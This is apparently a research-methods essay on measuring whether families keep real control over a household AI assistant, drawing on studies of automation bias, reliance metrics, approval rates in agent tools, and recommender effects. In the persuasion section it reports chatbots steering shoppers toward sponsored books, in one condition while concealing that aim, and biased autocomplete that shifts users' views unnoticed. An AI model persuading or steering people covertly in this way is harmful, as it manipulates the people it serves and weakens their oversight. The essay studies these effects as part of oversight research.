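Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) that people who experience a failure tend to check more afterwards. They asked 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that detected and diagnosed faults, and excluded one student who didn't follow the instructions. They warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half experienced failures during training, when it missed two of ten faults. Everyone then worked with the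 aid for 100 minutes, during which it missed two faults and misdiagnosed another.

| | Warned about failures | Warned and experienced failures |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The difference between the groups had almost disappeared by the second missed fault, when all the students had experienced at least one failure. Each group had only about a dozen students.

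The training had no effect on how carefully students checked the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the relevant readings, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check more when the aid reported no fault. A family that catches its assistant ordering the wrong cereal may similarly read the next shopping list more carefully but not check whether the assistant left anything off the calendar.

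Involving a second person doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and experts as well as novices.

### How much checking is enough

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to treating missed failures as proof of complacency. Someone watching several things cannot look at all of them at once, so even an observer who divides their attention optimally will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore shows complacency only if the person checked less than that observer would have.

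Their objection means that researchers must measure what people looked at, as well as what they caught. They must also work out how much checking would have been worthwhile. In a simple case, a check is worth making if

pdL > c

where p is the probability of an error, d is the probability that a check would find it, L is the loss if it goes through, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose Anna needs a minute to read a shopping list, values that minute at 30 cents, and would catch 90% of the errors in it. If one list in 50 contains a wrong product that wastes $4, reading the list saves her an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × $4, or about 7 cents. That is less than her minute is worth, so she is right to skip it. But if one list in 1,000 contains a product that could cause an allergic reaction, and she would pay $5,000 to prevent one, reading the list is worth 0.001 × 0.9 × $5,000, or $4.50, and skipping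 it is complacent.

The assistant gains real authority when Anna doesn't check what she approves, even if she is right not to check. A test of whether she notices errors could therefore show that gain without showing that she has been careless.

Bahner and colleagues partly addressed the objection by listing the readings that students needed to verify each diagnosis and calculating the share they had looked at. Students who later rejected the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. This share measures how thorough a check is, but not whether the check is worth the effort. A thorough check also doesn't guarantee that people will catch an error, since a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at everything they needed to reject it.

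*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation. The best strategy in that model was the same however reliable the automation was, but in the shopping example, the value of checking depends on the assistant's reliability. Researchers would therefore need to work out a standard for household decisions instead of borrowing one from aviation.

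### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Studies of AI advice often ask people to answer a question, show them the AI's answer, and let them change their own. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used a sequence like this. Two common measures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out as formulas, are

Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the advice / all decisions

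Switch fraction = decisions switched to match the advice / decisions with initial disagreement

Neither measure considers whether the advice was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) do:

RAIR = switches to right advice / (switches to right advice + refusals of right advice)

RSR = refusals of wrong advice / (refusals of wrong advice + switches to wrong advice)

RAIR covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and RSR covers the reverse.

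Suppose Anna and Ben each look at 100 pairs of grocery offers and say which offer in each pair is cheaper. Each initially disagrees with the assistant about 40 pairs, and the assistant is right about 30 of these and wrong about 10. Neither parent changes an answer that already matches the assistant's.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
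| Agreement fraction | 93% | 93% |
| Switch fraction | 83% | 83% |
| RAIR | 90% | 100% |
| RSR | 40% | 70% |

Anna and Ben agree with the assistant equally often, but Ben is better at recognising when it is wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two kinds of reliance by dividing RAIR by 1 − RSR, which gives 1.5 for Anna and 3.3 for Ben. A person who followed right and wrong advice equally often would score 1.

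When the decision is about a quantity, such as temperature, researchers can use the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people move towards the AI's answer. If Ben wants 21°C, the assistant suggests 18°C and he settles on 19°C, he has moved two-thirds of the way. The weight of advice doesn't measure whether the advice was good.

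These measures are harder to use at home because people rarely write down their own choice before they see the assistant's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that people can make their own prediction and consult the AI's recommendation before deciding. Someone who approves a menu without reading it may do neither. Many household suggestions also have no right answer, so it would be easier to test whether people check them against requirements the family has stated, such as a budget or a vegetarian meal.

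Researchers also disagree about what counts as relying too much on AI. About half of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review define over-reliance to include cases in which the person and the AI both start with a wrong answer and the person keeps it, even though the advice may not have changed the person's decision. A study of household authority would do better to count only cases in which the person might otherwise have chosen differently. Raees and Papangelis also found that few studies examine how reliance develops over time, which is what matters when a household overrides its assistant less and less often.

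### Tests with AI agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people check what they approve, with 1,053 paid testers. In each tester's session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these two rates come from different people, and those who got through more requests may have been quicker to approve them from the start.

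The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have had little reason to check carefully. Anthropic also used the results to support a product change that replaced most permission requests with an automated check, which rejected 89% of the same commands. The test still shows that a person's approval may mean little when an agent asks for it repeatedly.

People did better in a smaller experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-six participants each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28% of these errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their results.

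Most of the people who missed an error had checked something. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden error, participants did more than run the required checks, though some only repeated the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the error but didn't recognise it. Participants failed to fix the error in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking Anna whether she is sure about a shopping list would therefore be a poor substitute for testing whether she notices a mistake.

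Reading time may be more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the error, so the difference may overstate how much longer they spent looking for it.

Explanations may not help people catch mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode incorrect AI advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% of trials with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations did improve appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But a household that approves more suggestions after its assistant starts giving reasons may not be checking them any better.

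The way an agent displays its work also affects how well people check it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they had to review a long display of the agent's steps, and a new design reduced the time they spent finding errors. If an assistant's app changes between January and June, people might catch more errors in June even if they are no more careful.

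People may also check after giving approval. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 52.3% of the software practitioners surveyed said they check the result once an agent has finished. Anna might approve a shopping list without reading it but look carefully at the delivery. She could still return a wrong product, but she couldn't stop a message that had already been sent.

Most of these studies concern software or professional work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) is closer to household use, since it tested agents as daily assistants for tasks such as planning itineraries and exchanging currency. Participants could edit the agent's plan and then oversee each step, and the researchers assessed the quality of the plan separately from the accuracy of the actions. A household study could likewise measure separately whether people notice errors in a menu and whether they notice errors in the shopping that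 follows. However, the agents worked in a simulation, so the results didn't affect participants' lives.

### Approvals and interruptions

Companies don't need to plant errors to measure how often people approve an agent's actions or interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how these rates change with experience using Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. More experienced users interrupted it in around 9%.

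The rise in automatic approval doesn't by itself show that users lost authority. At the time, Claude Code asked before each action by default, so some users may have switched to the setting they preferred. They may also have given up little influence. Anthropic later reported that users approved 97% of individual permission requests, perhaps often without reading them, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Someone who stops approving every action but still reads the plan could keep most of their influence over the work.

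The rise in interruptions doesn't show that users kept their authority either. A person who approves each action can object by refusing permission, but once approval is automatic they have to interrupt. Suppose somebody objects to 9 turns in 100. They might refuse permission in 4 and interrupt 5 at first, then interrupt all 9 after switching to automatic approval. Their interruption rate would rise from 5% to 9% even though they objected no more often.

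People interrupt for some reasons other than to object. Anthropic found that 32% of interruptions were to give missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who dislike the product may leave before they reach 750 sessions, so experienced users could differ from newer ones in ways other than experience.

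Anthropic interprets the two increases together as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but neither figure includes the mistakes users missed. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better performance could explain why staff intervened less.

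These rates are even harder to interpret for a household, because people can't test a week's meals the way they can run software to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that the shift away from individual approvals may be slower or look different where results are harder to verify.

### Planting errors in a household

Suppose researchers plant 10 errors in month 1 and 10 more in month 6 for the household whose overrides fell from 20 to 4 per 100 suggestions. A planted error is a harmless wrong suggestion, inserted with prior consent to see whether people notice. Each one should break a requirement the family recently confirmed, such as by putting chicken on a vegetarian menu. Otherwise, the family might approve it because they like it.

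The expected share of planted errors that the family catches is E × d, where E is the probability that somebody looks at a suggestion and d is the probability that a person who looks recognises the error. In month 1, the family looked at 80% of suggestions. If they recognise seven in eight of the planted errors they look at, they will catch an average of 7 out of 10. If the assistant has learned their tastes and they still look at 80% in month 6, the average will still be 7. If they look at only 16% in month 6, it will fall to 1.4.

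If the family catches 7 errors in both months, that would support the explanation that the assistant has learned, though it would not rule out a change in their tastes. A fall from 7 to 2 would suggest that people have stopped checking.

Ten errors a month are too few to estimate one household's catch rate with confidence. For each result, the table gives a 95% Wilson interval, the range of underlying catch rates reasonably compatible with that result.

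| Share caught | 10 planted errors | 30 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40–89% | 52–83% |
| 20% | 6–51% | 10–37% |

With 10 planted errors in each month, the intervals for the catch rates overlap. A real difference is still possible, but comparing the months directly with Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the evidence for a change is suggestive at best. With 30 errors in each period, the same catch rates would give clearly separate intervals. To reach 30, researchers could plant 10 errors a month for three months at the start and again later, or combine results from several similar households. Combining households would show whether people generally check less, but not whether a particular family does.

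The errors must also be equally hard to spot in both periods. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed between 8% and 75% of the hidden errors, depending on the task. If the month 6 errors were harder, the catch rate could fall even though people checked just as carefully. Researchers could prepare one set of errors and assign them to the months at random.

The set should include things the assistant leaves out, such as a carton of milk, to test for errors of omission, and things it gets wrong, such as chicken on a vegetarian menu, to test for errors of commission. Researchers should report the two results separately, since Bahner and colleagues found that people can get better at catching one kind of error without improving at the other. They should also record who saw each suggestion and who caught the error, because Ben cannot catch a mistake on a list that only Anna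 receives.

### Consent and harmless mistakes

Everyone a planted error could affect should agree to the test beforehand. In Anna's family, that includes Ben and Clara, who is 16 and also needs a parent's permission. A nanny who cooks from the assistant's menus should also have a real chance to refuse. Participants need to know what kinds of errors to expect, how many there could be at most, and how to stop the test, but not when the errors will appear.

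Anthropic's testers knew that researchers were evaluating them but didn't know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. The test was harmless because the dangerous command never ran, even when a tester approved it. A household study could similarly remove a planted product before the order reaches the shop. It should avoid planting errors that involve allergens, medicines, messages to other people or a child's collection time, because failing to remove one of these could do serious harm.

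Removing a wrong product before delivery also prevents people from noticing the error when they unpack the shopping. For some errors, researchers could pay for a harmless substitute, such as the wrong shape of pasta, and let it arrive. This would show whether people who don't read the list still check what is delivered.

People also have less reason to look for harmless errors than for serious ones. If Anna misses the wrong pasta, she might still notice nuts in Clara's cereal. Researchers could include costly errors, such as a holiday booking for the wrong week, and block the purchase themselves. Even then, the results would apply only to similar decisions.

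The assistant must not learn from the planted errors. If Anna approves chicken on a vegetarian night, the assistant might treat this as a new preference and suggest more meat. Researchers would need to keep the planted suggestions and people's responses out of its memory, and tell the family afterwards which suggestions were planted.

### How planted errors affect vigilance

A family that knows about the test may check more carefully than usual. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, 80% of the students who had received only a warning still overlooked the first fault that the automated aid missed, so asking for consent need not make the test useless. But all the students received the warning, so we can't tell from the experiment how much they would have checked without it.

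Catching an error may have a stronger effect. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants learned after the first round that they had missed an error, suspected "a trap" and checked more thoroughly. But the effect of seeing a failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second result comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence about how long the effect lasts.

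Planted errors also make the assistant less reliable, which gives people a good reason to check more. If the assistant has learned the family's tastes, 5 of its 100 suggestions in month 6 are unwanted. Adding 10 planted errors raises the unwanted share from 5% to 14% (15 of 110). The test may therefore overestimate how carefully people check when nobody is planting errors.

Researchers could estimate this effect by recruiting a second group of households that agree to the same test but receive no planted errors until later. If the households receiving errors spend longer reading suggestions than the second group, or override more of the ordinary ones, the errors have probably made them more vigilant. Researchers could also analyse the first planted error of each month separately, because people see it before that month's other errors can put them on their guard. Each household would provide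 only one such observation a month, so collecting 50 a month would take 50 households.

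## Varying the suggestion to see whether the choice follows

Researchers can measure how much an assistant's suggestions influence a household's choices by changing the suggestions at random and seeing whether the choices change too. The suggestion effect is the resulting change in the probability of a choice. Planting errors only tests whether people notice mistakes. It can't identify a parent who reads every suggestion carefully but still chooses whatever the assistant puts first, or one who approves a menu unread but gets the meals the family would have picked anyway.

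### Accepted suggestions that changed nothing

Suppose Anna accepts 90 of the 100 products her assistant suggests, and would have bought 70 of those 90 without any suggestion. The assistant changed 20 purchases, but counting accepted suggestions would give 90.

Sato (2021), in *Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations*, defines the effect of recommending one item to one person as

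τ = Y₁ − Y₀

where Y₁ is 1 if the person would choose the item with the recommendation and 0 if not, and Y₀ is the same without the recommendation. The effect is therefore 1 if the recommendation causes the choice, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if it puts the person off. Nobody can observe both Y₁ and Y₀ for the same occasion, so researchers have to estimate the average effect by comparing occasions with and without the recommendation.

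A recommender with a higher acceptance rate can have a worse effect. In one of Sato's partly simulated datasets, people chose 30.8% of the films that one method recommended and 28.5% of those that another recommended. But they would have chosen 49.4% of the first method's films without a recommendation, so on average that method lowered the rate by 18.6 percentage points, while the other raised it by 28.0. Simulations can't show how often this happens in practice.

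Records of real chatbot users have a similar problem. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, linked people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their web browsing. People already used many of the brands the chatbots mentioned, as in "your Netflix download", so later visits to those brands' websites were often routine visits by existing customers.

Iannelli and Ai therefore looked at recommended brands that the user had not recently searched for or visited. In the week after a recommendation, 7.2% of users searched for the brand on Google, compared with 2.9% in similar periods before it. The share who visited a retailer's page for the brand rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. When a response recommended one brand but left out others of the same kind, searches for the recommended brand rose by 4.4 percentage points and searches for the others by 0.6. Even so, some users may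 already have had the recommended brand in mind when they started the conversation. The study did not observe purchases, and both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a marketing-analytics company.

### Surges in traffic on Amazon

Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, estimated how many clicks on Amazon's recommendations would have happened anyway. Someone looking at winter gloves might click on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat without the recommendation. The researchers call this a convenience click, because the recommendation only saves the person a search. A causal click would not have happened without the recommendation.

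The data came from people who had agreed to share their browsing history through Microsoft's Bing Toolbar. It covered 23.4 million visits by 2.1 million people to 1.38 million Amazon products between September 2013 and May 2014. About 30% of the visits came from recommendations.

The researchers could not switch the recommendations off, so they looked for a natural experiment, in which outside events do the work of random assignment. They searched for products whose visits suddenly rose at least fivefold while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed fairly steady. If interest in the recommended product hasn't changed, the extra clicks on it must come from more people seeing the recommendation. The causal click rate is then

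ρ = extra clicks on recommendations / extra visits to the page

For example, a page might normally receive 100 visits and 12 recommendation clicks a day. If 1,000 extra visitors produce 30 extra clicks, ρ is 3%. On an ordinary day, recommendations would then cause at most 3 of the 12 clicks, or 25%.

The real results were close to these invented figures. Sharma, Hofman and Watts found 4,774 surges, and about 90% of them met their main test for steady interest in the recommended products. They estimated a causal click rate of about 3% and concluded that at least 75% of recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway.

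The method assumes that steady direct visits mean steady interest. When George Saunders appeared on television to promote a new book, for instance, the interview could have made people curious about his older books too. The test for steady interest excludes clear cases of this, but it also tends to select recommended products that few people visit, which lowers the estimate. The people who respond to a surge may also differ from ordinary visitors. Ebooks were over-represented among the surges, and visitors during surges more often had a strong interest in that kind of product.

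Sharma, Hofman and Watts's estimate implies that recommendations caused about 8% of Amazon's product views. A randomized experiment on a Latin American shopping website gives the estimate some support. The website showed recommendations to some of its 600,000 participating users and not to others, and the recommendations increased page views per user by 5–9%.

The 25% figure could be too high or too low for a household assistant. It could be too low because a parent whose assistant fills the cart may never search for anything else, whereas someone who ignores a recommended hat on Amazon can easily search for another. It could be too high because an assistant that knows a family well will suggest many things the family would have bought anyway, whereas Amazon showed the same recommendations to everyone who viewed a product. The study also measured page views, not purchases.

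### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, use this kind of effect to measure how much power a company has over its users. They define performative power as

P = sup over f of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what the user would do if the company took action f, and dist measures how different the two are. The formula averages the expected difference over all users in the group U. The "sup" is the largest average that any action produces, or the limit that the averages approach if no single action reaches it.

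For a household assistant, we could set the distance to 1 if a family's dinner changes and 0 if it doesn't. If reversing the order of its suggestions would change 30 of 100 dinners, the assistant's performative power over dinner is at least 0.3. It may be higher, because another action, such as leaving a dish off the list, could change more dinners.

Hardt and colleagues use performative power to distinguish learning from steering. A company with little of it can at best predict what people will do from existing data, while a company with a lot can also steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. Similarly, an assistant may learn a family's tastes or change them, and override counts can't show which is happening. Like real authority, performative power isn't necessarily harmful.

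Hardt and colleagues propose estimating a lower limit for performative power by swapping the first two items on a list and measuring how much less often people choose the item that moved down. They assume that what one person sees does not affect what another person chooses. This assumption fails within a family, where one person's dinner depends on what another picks, so a household study should treat the family's dinner as a single choice.

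Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, used this method on search engines. Eighty-five volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their Google and Bing results before the page appeared. The setup took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. Over five months, the researchers collected 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

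Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it swapped places with the second. When it swapped places with the third, its share fell by 27 percentage points. On searches that normally showed ads or shopping boxes, the combined effect of moving the top result down one place and adding these elements was to cut its clicks by 66%.

Whichever result came first received the most clicks on average, but relevance still mattered, since Google's own top result received more clicks in first place than the other results did.

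The researchers assumed that rearranging one page would not change how people used the next. They kept the changes small, partly because the European Commission had stopped a similar test on Bing after a week, when larger changes made the results noticeably worse. They recruited participants personally or by email, so the group may not represent search users in general. The method can be used in a home, but the size of the effect may not be the same there, since clicking on a poor search result wastes only a few seconds.

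### Following every recommendation

Swapping results shows how far people follow a recommender. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, asked instead what people would watch if they always followed it. They used automated YouTube accounts (bots) to replay 125 real viewing histories. Four bots first watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched. The other three chose only from YouTube's recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, one a random sidebar video, and one a random homepage video.

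On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The gap was largest for people who watched the most far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mattered more than the recommender, which if anything had a moderating effect.

The experiment uses the gap between a person's real viewing history and the bot's as a measure of the person's preference. But people had chosen their videos while using YouTube, so earlier recommendations may have helped form those preferences. The experiment also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and its results apply only to YouTube after major changes to its algorithm in 2019.

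Researchers could adapt this method to a household by copying the assistant's memory into two test accounts. For a month, they would enter the family's real decisions in one account and accept the assistant's first suggestion every time in the other. If the second account's menus contained much more takeaway food, the family's own choices would be limiting how much takeaway the assistant suggests. If the menus were the same, the assistant's suggestions might already suit the family, or the family might be accepting whatever came first.

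The bots can also measure how quickly a recommender adapts. When bots with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos, far-right content essentially disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but some remained on the homepage after 90. A similar test could show how many meals pass before an assistant stops suggesting chicken once Clara becomes a vegetarian.

### Persuasion while shopping

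Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how much a chatbot can influence what people buy. They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book that they expected to receive. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. They assigned each participant to one of five conditions.

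| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to conceal its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

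Putting sponsored books first in the chatbot's list affected people's choices much less than what the chatbot said about the books did, so an experiment that changes only the order of suggestions could miss most of an assistant's influence. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot expressed reservations about the alternatives or described them blandly. However, the researchers did not randomise these tactics, so other features of the conversations may explain part of the link.

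The participants didn't seem to value their books less after the chatbot had persuaded them. When the researchers offered them $1 instead of the book, they kept the book about as often as people in the other groups. After learning which books were sponsored, the share of people in the persuasion groups who wanted to keep theirs was about five percentage points lower.

These were single sessions with one kind of product, and participants did not spend their own money. The chatbots also had explicit instructions to persuade. An assistant may favor some options without such instructions, but detecting this requires a different test.

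*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes two randomised studies that compare AI-written explanations presenting sustainability information plainly, with framing, or by appealing to what other people do. The studies use the same design for two kinds of item, which differ in how much people normally care about the choice. A household study could similarly vary how the assistant describes the same two options, both when the household is choosing a packet of pasta and when it is choosing a summer holiday.

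### Changing a choice and changing a preference

An assistant can get a family to choose curry on Thursday without making them like curry more. The clearest evidence that AI suggestions can change what people think, as well as what they do, comes from research on writing. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues asked 2,582 participants to write about subjects such as the death penalty and standardised testing. Some used an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. In a survey after the task, these participants' attitudes had moved towards that side.

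*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that most participants were unaware that the suggestions were biased. Warning people before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift in attitudes, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than ready-written arguments.

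Feeling in control may do little to protect people from an AI's influence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) combines interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 AI-assisted writing sessions. Writers often engaged with the AI's suggestions before they had finished forming their own ideas, then built on them. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. A parent might likewise feel in control of the family's menu because they can always refuse the AI's suggestions.

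A survey given right after a writing task can't show whether a change lasts. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment needs a follow-up in which the same people answer the questions again several weeks later, without the assistant, alongside a comparison group that received no biased suggestions. Recording what people do, such as which campaign they give money to, would also help show whether more than their survey answers changed.

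Researchers could randomly assign families to receive suggestions for either oat or wheat cereals for three months. The assistant would then stop suggesting cereals. A month later, after any leftover boxes had run out, each family would choose from the full range. If the families that had received oat suggestions still bought more oat cereal than the others, the suggestions would have had a lasting effect. The effect could still be welcome, because a family may have discovered a cereal it likes.

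### A trial with two acceptable dinners

To measure the effect on single choices, an assistant could offer Anna's family two dinners on each of 100 evenings. One is always a pasta dish (A) and the other a rice dish (B), but the recipes vary. The family has agreed beforehand that all the recipes are acceptable, and the two dishes take about the same time and money. The assistant lists the pasta first on 50 randomly selected evenings and the rice first on the other 50, with the same descriptions. The table shows an invented result.

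| | Pasta first | Pasta second |
|---|---|---|
| Family chose pasta | 42 | 18 |
| Family chose rice | 8 | 32 |

The suggestion effect is

42/50 − 18/50 = 0.84 − 0.36 = 0.48

Its approximate 95% interval is

0.48 ± 1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16/50 + 0.36 × 0.64/50)

or about 0.31 to 0.65. Moving pasta from second to first place therefore raised the probability of choosing it by an estimated 48 percentage points, and chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

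The family took the first dish on 74 of the 100 evenings, but on some of those evenings they would have chosen the same dish in either order. If nobody picks a dish because it comes second, we can estimate that the family would have chosen pasta regardless of order on 36% of evenings and rice on 16%, and that the order determined the choice on the remaining 48%. Attributing all 74 choices to the order would overstate its effect by more than half.

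Repeating the trial could help explain a fall in overrides. If the family had stopped looking at suggestions, the share of evenings decided by the order should rise. If its tastes had moved towards pasta, it should choose pasta more often in either order. The trial wouldn't show why its tastes had moved. Clara may have started liking pasta at school, for example.

### Indifference, repeated choices and small numbers

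A large suggestion effect may only mean that the family doesn't mind which dish it gets. Taking the first of two equally good dinners is a sensible way to save time. Before the trial, each person could rate how much they care which of the two dishes they get, and researchers could report the effect separately for pairs that matter to at least one person. The assistant could also accept "either" as an answer, which would let people delegate the choice openly.

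Another check could be to make the dish that comes first cost $5 more on some evenings. A family that has no preference between the dishes should then usually take the cheaper one. If it still takes the first dish nearly as often, it may not be reading the prices, or $5 may be too little to matter to it.

One dinner can also affect the next. A family that had pasta on Monday may want rice on Tuesday, whatever order the assistant lists them in. Leaving a few days between trial dinners would reduce this effect, and researchers could check whether the order at one dinner predicts the choice at the next. If Anna closes the app and asks again, the assistant should keep the same order, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' extension did for repeated searches. As with planted errors, the assistant should not learn from the family's responses.

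Small trials can mislead. If the family chose pasta on 8 of 10 evenings when it came first and 4 of 10 when it came second, the estimated effect would be 0.40, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.17. Even with 100 evenings in each of two trials, an effect near 0.48 would have to change by about 0.24 between trials for the change to be distinguishable from chance. That calculation treats the evenings as independent, so the real uncertainty may be greater. At five dinners a week, each trial would take 20 weeks, during which the family's habits could change.

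Combining several households would give a faster answer about the average family. Salvi and colleagues planned for 400 people in each group to detect a difference of about ten percentage points. A household trial would need its own sample size calculation because choices by the same family tend to resemble each other, so 100 dinners from one home provide less information about families in general than one dinner from each of 100 homes.

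### Consent

This trial is gentler than one with planted errors, since the family gets a dinner it has already accepted either way. It still needs the same consent from everyone who shares the dinners. They should know that the researchers will vary the order of the suggestions, but they don't need to know each evening's order in advance.

People who know about the trial may look harder at the second dish. Researchers could leave out the first few evenings, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did with each participant's first four days. This only helps if people stop thinking about the trial. Salvi and colleagues avoided the problem by recruiting people who had consented to studies involving deception, then telling them the truth. That suits a single shopping task better than an assistant a family relies on every day. If researchers also vary the descriptions, both versions should be true.

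### Withholding suggestions altogether

Because both dishes appear every time and only their order changes, the trial can't measure the influence of the list itself (agenda control) or what the family would have eaten if the assistant had suggested nothing. To find out, researchers could have the assistant withhold its suggestions on some randomly chosen evenings.

Suppose the family chooses pasta on 20% of evenings when it is not on the list, compared with 36% when it is listed second and 84% when it is listed first. Listing pasta second then adds 16 percentage points, and moving it to first place adds another 48. The full effect of suggesting pasta first would be 64 points, a third more than the effect found in the trial that varied only the order.

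However, withholding suggestions also takes away help. A tired family might order a takeaway because nobody has planned dinner, so the change in what they eat would reflect the assistant's usefulness as well as its influence on their tastes. The effect may also differ between one evening and a month, since the family might start planning its own meals again. Sharma, Hofman and Watts similarly expected people to search harder if Amazon removed all its recommendations.

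*New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing* (2018) describes an experiment that used five-day blocks to vary how people's browsers displayed recommended pages. A household study could use longer blocks of several weeks and ignore the first few days of each. It should also record everything the family eats, not just the dishes on the assistant's list, because a suggestion for pasta may replace a home-made soup that the assistant never mentioned.

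Neither version works when a standing rule lets the assistant buy coffee without asking. Researchers could instead randomise which of two acceptable coffees it orders. Unless somebody changes the order or sends the coffee back, the family gets whichever one the assistant ordered, and the effect is 1.

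## Varying the instruction to see whether the assistant follows

When an assistant buys coffee under a standing rule, it makes no suggestion for anyone to accept or refuse, but researchers can vary the rule and see whether the purchase changes. If Anna changes "coffee" to "decaffeinated coffee" and the assistant buys decaf, her instruction caused the change. If the assistant switches brands because the shop listed the same coffees in a different order, Anna had not chosen the brand.

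### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

If the assistant follows the family's instructions, its purchase should change when they ask for something different and stay the same when only an irrelevant detail changes. Both checks are needed, because an assistant that always bought the same coffee would pass the second, and one that picked at random would often pass the first, even though neither was responding to the request.

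Language models can also respond differently to identical requests, so researchers need to know how often the purchase changes when nothing else does. Suppose the assistant buys coffee in pairs of runs in a copy of the shop. The brand differs in 10 of 100 pairs when both runs have the same setup, and in 40 of 100 when the shop's list is in a different order in each. Reordering the list therefore adds about 30 percentage points. If the assistant buys decaf in 99 of 100 runs with the new instruction and in 2 of 100 with the old one, the instruction has an effect of 97 points. Anna decides whether the coffee contains caffeine, but the order of the list partly determines the brand.

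*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a related design. It keeps the shopping scenarios the same and changes the simulated shopper's preferences, so a purchase that used to be right can become wrong.

### A mock shop with eight products

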